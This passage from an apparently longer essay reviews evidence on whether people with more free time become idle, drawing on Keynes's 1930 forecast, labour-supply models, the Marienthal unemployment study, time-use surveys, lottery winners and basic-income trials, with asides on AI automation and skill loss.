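Governments can lose skills they need even without AI. When the United States wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a material used in them. According to a 2009 government audit, it had kept poor records and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. The government did learn to make Fogbank again, after a long delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Lost skills can sometimes be recovered, then, but the engineers who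 recovered this one were experts in related work, and a society that had delegated nearly everything to AI might have few such people left.

There is little evidence that AI makes institutions lose the ability to work without it. Riva and colleagues say that researchers have mostly inferred effects on organisations from studies of individuals. They cite a mathematical model in which accurate AI advice leads people to learn so little that their shared knowledge erodes, but nobody has observed this happening. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, workers kept some of the speed they had gained from an AI system when it went down. But this shows only how people manage during a temporary outage. A ministry that permanently took budget decisions back from AI would also have to train the next generation of staff.

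Skilled people may not be enough either if everything around them depends on automation. The rules allow airliners to cruise only 1,000 feet apart vertically because automatic systems hold their altitude precisely. If those systems all failed on the same day, well-practised pilots could still land safely. But controllers would have to space flights further apart, and many passengers could not travel until the systems were working again.

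## What economists expected people to do with free time

Long before AI existed, economists asked how people would live without much work to do. Their forecasts bear on the fourth premise, that people with free time fall idle. In the most famous one, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) expected machines to solve the problem of scarcity within a century, and dreaded what people would do next.

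### Keynes's forecast

Keynes published the essay as the Great Depression began, and argued that the slump hid a much longer rise in prosperity. Living standards had barely changed in the four thousand years before 1700, then risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States. He predicted that they would rise another four- to eightfold by 2030, which requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He also expected that machines would sometimes destroy jobs faster than employers found new uses for workers, a problem he called "technological unemployment" and considered temporary.

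Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which are for things that make them feel superior to others. A dry house meets an absolute need, while the biggest house in the street meets a relative need that only one household can satisfy. Keynes accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and then prefer to spend their energy on something other than getting richer.

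Keynes based the 15-hour week on how much work he thought people would want, not on a calculation of how much the economy of 2030 would need. He thought "the old Adam", or ingrained human nature, would be so strong that everybody would want some work, and that three hours a day would satisfy most people. He therefore expected them to share whatever work remained as widely as possible.

Even so, Keynes thought no country could look forward to an age of leisure without dread. He believed evolution had shaped people for the struggle to survive, and that without it they might suffer a general "nervous breakdown". As evidence, he cited the wives of well-to-do men, who no longer had to cook and clean but found nothing more amusing to do. He also cited rich people without duties or ties, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at living well.

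These are impressions of two small groups, and the wives are a doubtful example. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) reports that only about 10% of married women in Britain were in the labour force in 1931, and that many people saw married women's employment as a social problem. The wives may have been bored because so few other occupations were open to them. Keynes also expected that, with more experience, people would use their wealth quite differently from the rich of his day. He predicted a painful adjustment, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise, and he didn't suggest that idle people would lose control of their affairs.

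### Incomes and hours since 1930

Keynes was right about growth. Crafts reports that British income per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level. But men's average working time fell only from 2,500 hours a year to 1,840, or from about 48 hours a week to 35 with holidays spread over the year. A 15-hour week would be 780 hours a year. American workers averaged 34.2 hours a week in 2024, and full-time workers 42, according to official figures cited by Econlib, compared with about 47 in Keynes's day.

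People have gained more free time than these figures suggest, because they now live much longer after they stop working. A 20-year-old British man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than 16 in 2011. Crafts calculates that his expected lifetime waking hours outside paid work rose by 58% over that period, from about 169,000 to 268,000, with nearly 70% of the gain coming in retirement. Crafts also estimates that Keynes might have predicted a 53% rise, slightly less than the actual one, assuming a 15-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts forecast in the 1930s.

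Some of the extra time went to housework, which men do more of now that more women have paid jobs. Leisure alone rose by about 42%, compared with about 56% in the Keynes-style forecast, though Crafts had to guess how much housework men did in 1931. People have to save for longer retirements, which also helps explain why the working week is still so long.

### A simple model of working hours

A rise in pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. If a plumber's hourly rate doubles, she can afford to work less (the income effect), but each hour off costs her twice as much in lost pay, which gives her a reason to work more (the substitution effect).

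A standard model shows which effect is stronger. It assumes that people choose their hours to make this quantity, their utility, as large as possible:

c^(1−s)/(1−s) − a·h^(1+1/t)/(1+1/t)

Here *c* is consumption and *h* is hours of work. The number *s* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and *a* measures how unpleasant work is. The higher *t* is, the more slowly work becomes unpleasant as hours increase. People spend what they earn and have no other income, so *c* = *wh*, where *w* is the hourly wage.

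People add hours of work until the value of what another hour's pay buys equals the unpleasantness of working that hour, which happens when w·c^(−s) = a·h^(1/t). Substituting *wh* for *c* and solving for *h* gives hours proportional to w^((1−s)/(s+1/t)). The exponent is the elasticity, roughly the percentage change in hours when the wage rises by 1%.

Hours fall as wages rise if *s* is greater than 1. When *s* is exactly 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra pound, so an hour's work at double pay is worth the same as before and hours don't change. When *s* is 1.5, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra pound to about 35% of what it was, so an hour's work at double pay is worth only 71% as much as before and people work less. With *s* at 1.5 and *t* at 1, the elasticity of hours with respect to wages is −0.2 (−0.5 ÷ 2.5).

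That value fits the long-run record. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found that hours worked have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and over history. In the 2016 version, they use rough yearly averages of 2% growth in productivity and a 0.4% fall in hours, which give an elasticity of about −0.2. They conclude that Keynes was right about the direction of change but "wildly off quantitatively".

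The table shows how far off Keynes was. It starts from a 48-hour week and compares an elasticity of working hours with respect to wages of −0.2 with the −0.56 needed to reach 15 hours when wages rise eightfold.

| Hourly wage compared with 1930 | Weekly hours, elasticity −0.2 | Weekly hours, elasticity −0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 42 | 33 |
| 4 times | 36 | 22 |
| 8 times | 32 | 15 |
| 336 times | 15 | 2 |

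At 2% growth a year, wages would take about 290 years to rise 336-fold. The −0.56 assumes an eightfold rise in hourly pay, but Keynes predicted an eightfold rise in living standards. Someone who works 15 hours instead of 48 at eight times the wage earns only 2.5 times as much. To be eight times richer from work alone, they would need about 26 times the hourly wage, and the elasticity would be about −0.36. Either way, Keynes expected people to choose free time over money much more readily than they have.

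The model predicts British men's working hours quite well. If their hourly pay had risen 5.15-fold, as income per person did, the model would predict a week of just under 35 hours, and they actually worked just over 35. Their hourly pay probably rose somewhat more than that, so the match is partly luck.

Studies of individuals fit less well. They usually find that higher wages slightly lengthen hours, according to *Reconciling Micro Elasticities with the Macro Decline in Labor Supply* (2026). *Labor Supply Across Countries and Over Time* (Fukui, 2025) estimates *s* from how much American lottery winners cut their earnings, and gets only 0.2 to 0.8, too low for rising wages to shorten hours. The 2026 paper attributes the mismatch to studies of individuals holding other income fixed. As a whole country gets richer, income from savings and property grows along with wages, which gives people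 a further reason to work less.

### Choice or law

Using data from 160 countries, Gethin and Saez (2026) argue in *How Much Does the World Work?* that economic growth does not shorten hours for people of prime working age. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, worked about 30 hours a week on average in 1900 and work about the same today. Men work less than they did, but more women have paid jobs, and the two changes cancel out. Teenagers and old people work less in richer countries, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and pensions, because national income no longer predicts hours in these age groups once schools and pensions are taken into account. In the richest countries, limits on working time and rules on overtime and paid leave seem to matter most.

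These averages leave out cooking, cleaning and childcare, so they can't show how much free time people had. Boppart and Krusell also reply to this kind of argument that, over a long enough period, institutions respond to what people want. Richer voters may demand pensions and longer holidays because they would rather have time than money.

Both accounts could be partly true. If people shorten their own hours when they can afford to, higher pay from automation would be enough to give them more leisure, but if shorter hours come mainly from laws, people would also need enough political power to get those laws passed.

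### Why people kept working

One explanation for the missing leisure is that people kept finding new things to want. The economist Kaushik Basu, in a 2024 Project Syndicate article, cites Joseph Stiglitz's view that Keynes misjudged how much people want to consume. Someone who could stop at one television may prefer to work longer and have one in every room. In the model, with *t* still equal to 1, Keynes's forecast requires an *s* of about 3.5, which means that doubling a person's consumption would cut the value of an extra pound to about 9% of what it was. People would have to tire of buying things very quickly, and new products make that less likely.

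Basu also thinks Keynes underestimated competition for status, which can keep hours long even if everybody would like more free time. If two families each work ten extra hours a week to afford the only flat near a good school, the rent rises and one of them still goes without. Neither can safely cut back alone, much like the thousand firms that each replaced their managers. A law that gave both families longer holidays could help them, because neither would fall behind. According to Basu, Americans work about 300 hours a year more than the French and take fewer days off than Europeans, who have a legal right to at least four weeks of paid holiday. Those figures fit the status explanation, but the difference could have other causes, such as taxes.

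Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, blamed inequality in a 2012 article for Project Syndicate. He argued that the well-off had taken most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, so most people were not four or five times richer than in 1930 and had less reason to cut their hours. Boppart and Krusell also mention stagnant median wages as a possible reason American hours stopped falling. But inequality can't be the whole explanation, because with an elasticity of −0.2, even a worker whose pay had risen eightfold would choose to work about 32 hours a week.

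People may also work because they like it. In Britain, average paid work among highly educated men of working age rose from 320 minutes a day in 1974 to 332 in 2014, while among men with little education it fell from 356 to 318. Crafts notes that the best-educated men had been the leisure class early in the twentieth century. Perhaps highly educated men's jobs became more interesting, although better pay could have had the same effect. Birinci, Karabarbounis and See attribute part of the recent rise in work in rich countries outside the United States to a fall in the "disutility" of work, which is *a* in the model. With the same values of *s* and *t* as before, halving *a* would lengthen a 32-hour week to about 42 hours.

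If there were little work left to do, people who work for status would probably find something else to compete over, and people who enjoy work might look for projects that resemble it. Neither group seems likely to become idle, but people who enjoy their jobs would lose that enjoyment as well as their pay.

### When nobody needs the work

The model assumes that people can work as many hours as they like at the going wage, and AI could make that false. If a machine can do a job for €2 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more than that for the same work. With an elasticity of −0.2, the formula predicts that halving the wage lengthens the week from 48 hours to 55, because people try to protect their incomes. They may well want those extra hours, but if firms no longer need workers, nobody will offer them.

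Their living standards would then depend on income that the model leaves out. Fukui adds it by writing consumption as *c* = *wh* + *T*, where *T* is money that doesn't come from work, such as dividends, rent or a state benefit. A person who works no hours can consume only *T*.

This kind of income could bring about Keynes's 15-hour week much sooner than higher wages, because it makes people richer without raising the pay they give up for each hour off. With *s* at 1.5 and *t* at 1, a person whose wage had not risen would choose to work 15 hours a week if *T* were about 1.9 times their old full-time earnings. With *s* at 1.75 and *t* at 0.5, the elasticity is still −0.2, but *T* would have to be about 3.5 times their old earnings. Both are much easier to imagine than a wage 336 times as high. If AI made people rich as owners while jobs still existed, many might choose to work very little.

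People without such income would get their free time differently. For example, two warehouse workers might stop work in the same week. One has inherited shares that pay €40,000 a year and resigns. The other loses the job to a robot and receives €9,000 a year in benefits. Both gain about 40 free hours a week, so a study that only counted hours would find no difference between them, even though only the first chose to stop working. If the second worker spends the next year on the sofa, the cause could be poverty, rejection or hopelessness, so that year would be weak evidence that free time itself makes people idle.

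Skidelsky thought rich countries were already distributing free time badly in 2012. Most people with jobs still worked about 40 hours a week, while a growing minority had "unwanted leisure thrust upon them" because they were unemployed, had too few hours or had been forced out of the labour market. He feared that automation would eventually divide society into a minority of producers, professionals, supervisors and speculators, and a majority with no useful work.

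The source of *T* also matters for control, because someone who lives on a state payment has neither a worker's leverage nor a shareholder's legal claim on profits.

### Who gets the time and the pay

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people are too quick to assume that less work means unemployment. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), he points out that an economy with 40% unemployment and one with a three-day week involve roughly the same total amount of work, so whether the result is a catastrophe or a "wonderland" depends on distribution.

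In a hypothetical town, 100 people each work five days a week for €150 a day. AI then lets the town produce as much as before with 300 days of work a week instead of 500. If employers dismiss 40 people, the other 60 still earn €750 a week and the 40 earn nothing. If everyone moves to a three-day week, all 100 earn €450. Total pay is €45,000 a week in both cases.

Sharing the work therefore gives everyone more free time but cuts everyone's pay by 40%. To keep weekly pay the same, daily pay would have to rise by two thirds, to €250. The town produces as much as before and its weekly wage bill has fallen by €30,000, so it can afford the raise if the AI costs little to run. But that money might go to the firms' owners or the company that sells the AI instead of the workers, which could leave most people poorer even if the work is shared equally.

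Tabarrok argues from history that societies can share work well. American working time has fallen by about 40% since 1870, from nearly 3,000 hours a year to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. The share of a person's whole life spent working fell from about 30% to about 10%. He expects AI to make many people more productive, including those with fewer skills, and suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" and create more holidays.

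Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reports that executives are using the hours AI saves to produce more instead of sending staff home early. Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, said that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, but that he could now get 20 hours of work done. A few executives don't represent the whole economy, and a firm that wants more output may also hire more people. But their accounts suggest that faster work won't automatically lead to shorter hours.

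Some work is also hard to share. If AI replaces a town's bus drivers but not its nurses, the drivers can't take over two of the nurses' five days without years of training. The drivers would be unemployed and the nurses would still work five days, even if everyone in the town preferred a three-day week.

History may also be a poor guide because American workers had leverage when their hours were falling, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that leverage. Tabarrok, however, says governments have more control over how people share work than over AI's effect on the total amount of work.

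The comparison is also most useful while much work remains. A town that needs 300 days of labour can lay some people off or give everyone a shorter week. If AI did everything, 100% unemployment and a zero-day week would be the same, and the town could only choose how to divide income.

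## What people do when they lose or leave their work

Many people already live without paid work because they have lost their jobs or retired. If free time makes people idle, as the fourth premise holds, we should see it in how they spend their days. The best-known evidence for the premise comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933) found that the villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it.

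### A village without work

Marienthal had grown up around a textile factory, which closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Two years later, 367 of the village's 478 households had nobody in work. When an employer lays off only some of its staff, it may start with the least energetic, so a researcher who finds those people listless can't tell whether unemployment made them so. Marienthal largely avoids this problem because nearly everyone there lost their job.

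According to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*, the fieldwork lasted from November 1931 to May 1932. The researchers kept a file on every household, recorded 62 life histories, and gathered meal records, club membership figures and children's Christmas wishes. One psychologist, Lotte Danziger, lived in the village for about six weeks. The researchers were not to come merely as observers, so they also handed out clothes, taught dressmaking and arranged free medical consultations. This work gave them a reason to visit people at home and talk to them.

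Before the factory closed, Marienthal had been known for its dances, and its workers had read a great deal. Between 1929 and 1931, loans from the workers' library fell by 49%, even though the library had stopped charging for them and had recently acquired more books. The villagers had once been proud of the park opposite the factory, but after the closure weeds covered its paths and nobody looked after it, although hundreds of people had time to.

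The researchers hid at a window and counted how often 100 people stopped as they walked along the main street around noon. Of the 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with three of the 32 women. They also timed 50 people who walked some distance without stopping. Ten of the 17 women walked at about three miles an hour, but only seven of the 33 men did, and more than half of the men walked at only two.

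Eighty people recorded what they did in each hour of a day. A 33-year-old man woke his sons for school, fetched wood and water, and went out to avoid his wife's questions about what to cook. His entry for the rest of the morning was "In the meantime midday comes around." He spent an hour of the afternoon visiting a shop three minutes from his home. The researchers classified each half-day by its main activity and found that men spent about two thirds of their mornings doing nothing in particular or only small chores. They spent another 14% of their mornings at the Workmen's Club, mostly playing cards or chess.

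The women's days were full. Housework, washing and children took up 91% of their mornings, and Jahoda and colleagues describe the women as unpaid but not really unemployed. Many had once done this housework late at night, after eight hours in the factory. Yet nearly all of them wanted to go back to the factory, and often said money was not the only reason. One 29-year-old said she wasn't really alive when she was stuck at home alone.

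The villagers also withdrew from politics. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, even though unemployed readers paid a reduced price, while subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics fell by only 27%. Party membership fell by a third between 1927 and 1931. These figures start two years before the closure, so unemployment may not explain the whole decline. Organisations that offered practical benefits did better. The cycling club, which helped its members with insurance, did not shrink, and a cremation society grew. The villagers still had the energy to complain about one another. Anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while on relief rose from nine in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and most of the later accusations were false.

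Other details are inconsistent with general idleness. More than four fifths of households kept an allotment, and many grew flowers as well as food. The theatre club staged four productions in 1929, when people were in shock, and ten in 1930. About fifty women joined the dressmaking course, which the team extended because it was so popular. The researchers also gathered most of their material on people's attitudes in December and January, when allotments need little work and cold homes make it tempting to stay in bed.

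In the foreword to the American edition, Lazarsfeld admitted that the team probably never had good sampling procedures and had developed its categories by intuition. The villagers who remained may also have been less energetic than average, because sixty people, mostly young, had already emigrated. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins. Lazarsfeld came from Vienna's socialist movement, and many socialists at the time expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel. The team found resignation instead, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect what the team hoped to see.

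### Where lost working hours go

Modern surveys are less vivid but cover many more people. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013), in *Time use during the great recession*, used diaries in which Americans each recorded one day between 2003 and 2010. According to their 2011 draft, *Time Use During Recessions*, they compared states where the recession was severe with states where it was mild, which helps separate the recession's effects from changes that were happening everywhere.

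By published estimates, people spent about 30% of the work hours they lost in the recession on unpaid work at home, such as cooking and repairs, and about 50% on leisure, mostly sleep and television. They spent only 2% to 6% looking for a job. A draft of the study, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Did Time Use Change in the Recession* (2012), also put about 12% of the lost hours into people's own health care, education and civic activities.

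So people did take on more useful tasks, but not nearly enough to fill the time. We can't count all the extra leisure as idleness. Someone who used to get up at five for an early shift may badly need the sleep. The estimates also describe whole populations during a slump, including people who kept their jobs on shorter hours. Most of those who had lost a job presumably expected to find another, so they had less reason than a permanently jobless person to take up something that needs years of practice.

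The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025, also found that adults with children at home spent more time on household activities if they had no job (3.1 hours a day) than if they had one (1.7 hours). Among adults with a child under six, those without a job spent 3.3 hours a day on childcare, compared with 1.7 for those with one. But the adults without jobs include parents who gave up work to look after their children, so we can't infer that a warehouse worker who lost a job would become equally busy at home.

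### Young men and computer games

Young men are a common example of entertainment making people idle. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) compares American time diaries from 2004–2007 with those from 2014–2017. Men aged 21 to 30 cut their paid work by 1.8 hours a week and gained 2.3 hours of leisure. Their recreational computer use rose from 3.3 to 6.1 hours a week, mainly because they played more video games. Among men aged 31 to 55, such use stayed at about two hours.

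The increase was largest among young men without jobs, whose computer time rose from 5.4 hours a week to 12. By the end, they spent more time on computers than on socialising. But that was still less than two hours a day, and they had much more free time than that.

The figures alone don't show whether men played more because they were working less, or worked less because games had improved. To separate these explanations, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues estimated how people divide up extra free time. Among young men, 1% more leisure went with about 2.5% more recreational computer use. The researchers assumed that sleep and personal care had not become much more enjoyable. They used the change in time spent on those activities, together with their estimates, to calculate how much computer use would have risen without better technology. Extra free time explained a little over a third of the rise,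 and they attributed the rest to better technology.

They then calculated that better games and computers had made an hour of free time about 2.5% more valuable to young men. If young men respond to pay as economists usually assume, this would cut their working hours by 2.2%, nearly half of the decline recorded in the diaries. The researchers attribute almost all of the much larger fall in work during the Great Recession to other causes, such as a lack of jobs.

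If the estimate is right, entertainment can draw people away from work as well as fill their time after they lose it. It could also draw people away from more demanding hobbies, although in these diaries young men mainly gave up television. Gaming is not always idle, since it can involve leading a team of friends through a difficult contest.

### What retirees do

Retirees have as much free time as the unemployed, but most have a pension and have known for years that they would stop working. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025), Americans aged 65 to 74 had 6.5 hours of leisure a day and those over 75 had 7.6, compared with 3.8 for those aged 35 to 44. Some people over 65 still work, so the figures for retirees alone would be somewhat higher.

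Television takes up the largest share of this time, roughly four hours a day. Older people don't seem to use much of the rest to see friends. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026), those aged 65 and over spent about 34 minutes a day socialising in 2025, almost exactly the average for all ages. They spent another 34 minutes relaxing and thinking, about twice as long as people aged 25 to 34. But they spent 2.7 hours a day on household activities, more than younger people did.

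In a 2015 American government survey, about 24% of people aged 65 and over had volunteered for an organisation in the previous year, slightly below the average for all adults. But the typical older volunteer gave 94 hours, compared with 52 for volunteers of all ages. Free time apparently lets people who already want to volunteer do much more of it, but few others seem to start because of it.

The effect of retirement on health is harder to measure. Illness makes many people retire early, so retirees would be less healthy than workers of the same age even if retirement did no harm. Several studies address this by looking at changes in health around the age at which people qualify for a pension. Turning 65, for example, leads many people to retire but doesn't suddenly make anyone ill. If health changes at that age by more than normal ageing would explain, retirement is a likely cause.

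Studies have found conflicting effects of retirement on health. Norma Coe and Gema Zamarro (2011) used pension ages in several European countries and found that retirement improved people's general health. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues (2020) studied a policy that let older workers in parts of Austria leave work three years earlier than workers elsewhere. They found that retiring a year earlier raised men's risk of premature death by 6.8% but had no significant effect on women's. The Austrian workers left through a scheme of extended unemployment benefits, so their retirement resembled job loss in some ways.

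Studies of memory are more discouraging. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and 11 other European countries, and concluded that early retirement made people markedly worse at recalling lists of words. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello (2013) then showed that pension ages in these countries were linked to how much schooling people had received, and that schooling explained a large part of the effect. But Eric Bonsang and colleagues (2012), who followed the same Americans over time, also found that retirement harmed memory and other mental abilities.

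Some loss therefore seems likely, which modestly supports Russell's worry that people stay competent because they have to. But a person who recalls fewer words from a list may still judge a budget well. These studies also began with people in their fifties or older, so they can't show how a 25-year-old who never expected to work would develop.

### What else people lose with a job

Unemployed people differ from workers in more than their free time. Four other losses could explain much of their inactivity.

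The first is income. When the factory closed, families in Marienthal had to live on about a quarter of what they had earned before. Jahoda and colleagues sorted families by attitude and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for the size and ages of the household. Families with plans and hopes had 34 schillings a month, resigned ones 30, despairing ones 25 and apathetic ones 19. With five schillings less, parents might have to keep a child at home because they couldn't get the child's shoes repaired. Income may have affected attitude, but energetic families may also have found more money.

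The relief system itself discouraged activity. Anyone who did any paid work could lose their benefits, and one man lost his after earning a little by playing the mouth organ. Payments also shrank over time and could stop altogether. Someone in that position can't safely turn a hobby into a small business, however much free time they have. Experiments with cash grants are a better test of what people do when money comes without such conditions.

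Unemployed people also lose status. When the researchers asked men in Marienthal for their occupation, 52% wrote "unemployed". Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used a survey that followed the same Germans for years to separate the effects of status and free time. Long-term unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. Their days had probably changed very little, but other people no longer expected them to look for work.

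Unemployment also tends to come at a time people haven't chosen. A teacher who knows she will retire in June can join a choir in spring and arrange to look after her grandchildren in autumn. In Marienthal, rumours persisted that a Czech industrialist would restart the looms. People who think they may be back at work next month have little reason to start anything long-term, and by the time they give up hope they may no longer have the energy.

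Finally, people without work have free time when their friends with jobs do not. In 2014, Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim reported that unemployed Americans' mood improves at weekends almost as much as workers' does, largely because other people are free to see them. A man who is free on a Tuesday morning may watch television because everyone he would like to play football with is at work.

This last explanation doesn't fit Marienthal well, because the men there had plenty of company. They stood about in groups and told one another tall stories about tigers and ghosts at the club, but having company didn't lead them to do much together. Jahoda and colleagues do suggest that living among other unemployed people made unemployment easier to bear, and that despair might begin at a higher income in towns where most people still had jobs.

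### If everyone stopped working

If machines did all paid work and everyone had a secure, comfortable income, the poverty that wore down Marienthal would be gone, and people would no longer be penalized for earning a little. Friends would be free at the same time if they kept some common timetable. Without one, they might find it harder to meet, even though nobody was at work.

Most of the shame of unemployment would probably disappear too, because having no job would no longer set anyone apart. But a skilled printer might still miss being good at something that other people needed. That loss doesn't depend on comparison with employed neighbours, so it could remain even if nobody had a job.

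People who wanted to keep working would still have to stop at a time they didn't choose. A secure income would make the change less frightening, but it wouldn't give a 40-year-old surgeon the years that a retiring teacher has to plan. People born later wouldn't have this problem because they would never expect a career, but they also wouldn't have a working life in which to develop habits and interests.

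Retirement is therefore a closer comparison than unemployment, since most retirees have a steady income, a respectable status, time to prepare and friends who have also stopped working. They still watch a lot of television, so poverty and shame can't be the only reasons people spend free time on undemanding things. Age and poor health account for some of the difference between retirees and younger people, but nobody has observed a whole society of healthy young adults with secure incomes and no jobs.

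The women of Marienthal were as poor as their husbands and had lost the same jobs, but there was no evidence that they lost their sense of time as the men did. They still had meals to cook and children to wash, and these duties to other people may have kept their days in order without a wage. If machines also took over the cooking and much of the childcare, a secure income would not replace those duties, and people would have to find or invent new ones.

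## What people do when given money or free hours

Unemployed people lose income and status when they gain free time, and most retirees gain it only once they are old. Researchers can better isolate the effect of free time by studying people who were given free hours, or enough money to work less. A lottery winner can resign without becoming poor, and a worker whose government shortens the legal work week keeps their job. If these people became idle, hardship and shame would be unlikely explanations.

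### Lottery winners

Chance decides who wins a lottery, so people who win different amounts should otherwise be much alike. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, a 2017 study of a large sample of Swedish players by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, found that winners' earnings fell modestly straight after the win and stayed lower. The fall was similar across sex, age and education, but larger for winners than for their spouses. Using a model of a whole working life, the researchers estimated that an extra dollar of unearned income would lead a 20-year-old to earn 17 cents less over their lifetime, and a 60-year-old 4 cents less.

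American lottery winners reduced their earnings more than Swedish winners did. Mikhail Golosov and co-authors (2024) used administrative records to compare winners with people who won later. Assuming that winners spread the prize over the rest of their lives, they calculated that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given year cut earnings from work by about 50 cents. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compare both lottery studies with their own experiment. They report that yearly earnings fell by about 2% of the total prize in the United States and 1% in Sweden. The average American prize was $181,200 per adult after tax, so 2% would be about $3,600 a year.

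Vivalt and colleagues report that people who stopped working altogether accounted for about half of the American response and 40% of the Swedish response over five years. The rest came from people who kept a job but earned less from it.

These studies are weak evidence about idleness, because earnings records don't show what people do outside work. A winner who earns $3,600 less may spend the extra time learning the cello or doing nothing. Most prizes were also too small to retire on. The average Swedish prize was about $2,600 per adult, and even $181,200 would support a frugal person for less than a decade.

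### A thousand dollars a month

Vivalt and colleagues' own experiment recorded what people did with their time. The non-profit OpenResearch, whose funders included Sam Altman, ran it with 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois. Two charities paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, and paid the others $50 a month for comparison. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%. Recipients could spend the money as they liked and kept it if they worked. The researchers used surveys, employers' records and an app in which participants logged everything they had done on randomly chosen days.

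In the latest version of the study, from January 2026, Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about the same amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year, or about 5%, lower than it would have been otherwise.

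Recipients spent more of the time they no longer worked on leisure than on anything else. The researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement. They found no significant rise in degrees or new businesses, and recipients' jobs were no better than other people's. In a companion study, the money did not increase political participation.

But recipients also gave up much less work than the standard economic model predicts. The extra money was worth about a third of what a typical participant earned. The model, with the values used earlier to reproduce the long decline in working hours, predicts that a permanent income of that size would shorten the working week by 14% to 18%. The actual fall was about 4% to 6%. Some of the difference may be because the payments ended after three years, and some because many low-paid jobs have fixed hours. At the start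 of the study, 44% of participants with jobs wanted to work more or less than they did.

The average also obscures large differences between people. If four more people in every hundred have no job, and each would otherwise have worked 32 hours a week, average hours fall by about 1.3 even if everybody else works as before. Much of the extra free time therefore probably went to a few people who each gained a lot of it, and we can learn very little from the average about how they lived.

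Interviews in OpenResearch's *Key Findings* give some idea of the range. Nathan cut his 50-hour week in half to spend time with his four-year-old son, and they fished, gardened and fixed cars together. Shawn, who was working 72 hours a week when the study began, later took a break from work and spent it "playing a game really, but it's good". A time diary might record both as leisure, though Shawn's break fits the definition of idleness better than Nathan's time with his son does. Even so, someone who has been working such long hours may simply need rest.

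### Eleven minutes a day

A fall of 1.3 hours a week is about 11 minutes a day. By the third year the effect had grown to 1.7 hours a week, or about 15 minutes a day. The table converts the third-year results for several activities to minutes a day. It also shows the average prediction from more than 90 users of a forecasting website for social scientists.

| Activity | Actual change, minutes a day | Average forecast, minutes a day |
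|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −15 | −10 |
| Sleep | −8 | +5 |
| Leisure with other people | +7 | +43 |
| Leisure alone | +4 | +30 |
| Housework and errands | +6 | +15 |

The forecasters were roughly right about work but expected more than six times as much extra leisure as recipients took. Their guesses also don't add up, since people who work 10 minutes less can't gain 73 minutes of leisure without giving up something else. Apparently even people who study or forecast society can easily and greatly overestimate how idle money makes people.

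Television is not a separate category in these results. Even if recipients spent all four extra minutes of solitary leisure watching it, that would add little to the roughly two and a half hours the average American already watches each day. Seven more minutes with other people is a proportionally larger change, since Americans socialise for about 34 minutes a day, though the study's category is broader and includes meals and entertainment.

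Care and study barely changed. Enrolment in college or other education after high school was only 0.2 percentage points higher in the final year, but the same forecasters had expected a rise of 4.4 points. They had overestimated the increase in study as well as the increase in leisure. Recipients mostly lived as they had before, with a little more money and slightly more free time.

Most of these small changes could be due to chance. The estimates for leisure were not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of activities they tested. The fall in sleep is also odd, because Americans who lost work in the 2008 recession slept more. In the 2024 results, which averaged all three years, OpenResearch found that recipients spent five more minutes a day driving, one of the few clear changes. Perhaps some could now afford to go out more or run a car.

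### Other cash trials

A German basic income pilot that reported results in 2025 found no fall in working hours. It paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with more than 1,500 others. Participants were between 21 and 40 and lived alone on middle incomes. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group. But with so few recipients, the pilot could easily have missed a fall of an hour or two a week.

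Participants' circumstances may also explain part of the difference from the American result. When the American trial began, during the pandemic, only 58% of recipients had a job. By the end, 72% did, compared with 74% of the comparison group. Many recipients could therefore work less by spending another month looking for a job, which is easier than persuading an employer to accept a 38-hour week. Most of the Germans already had jobs, so they would have had to cut their hours or quit.

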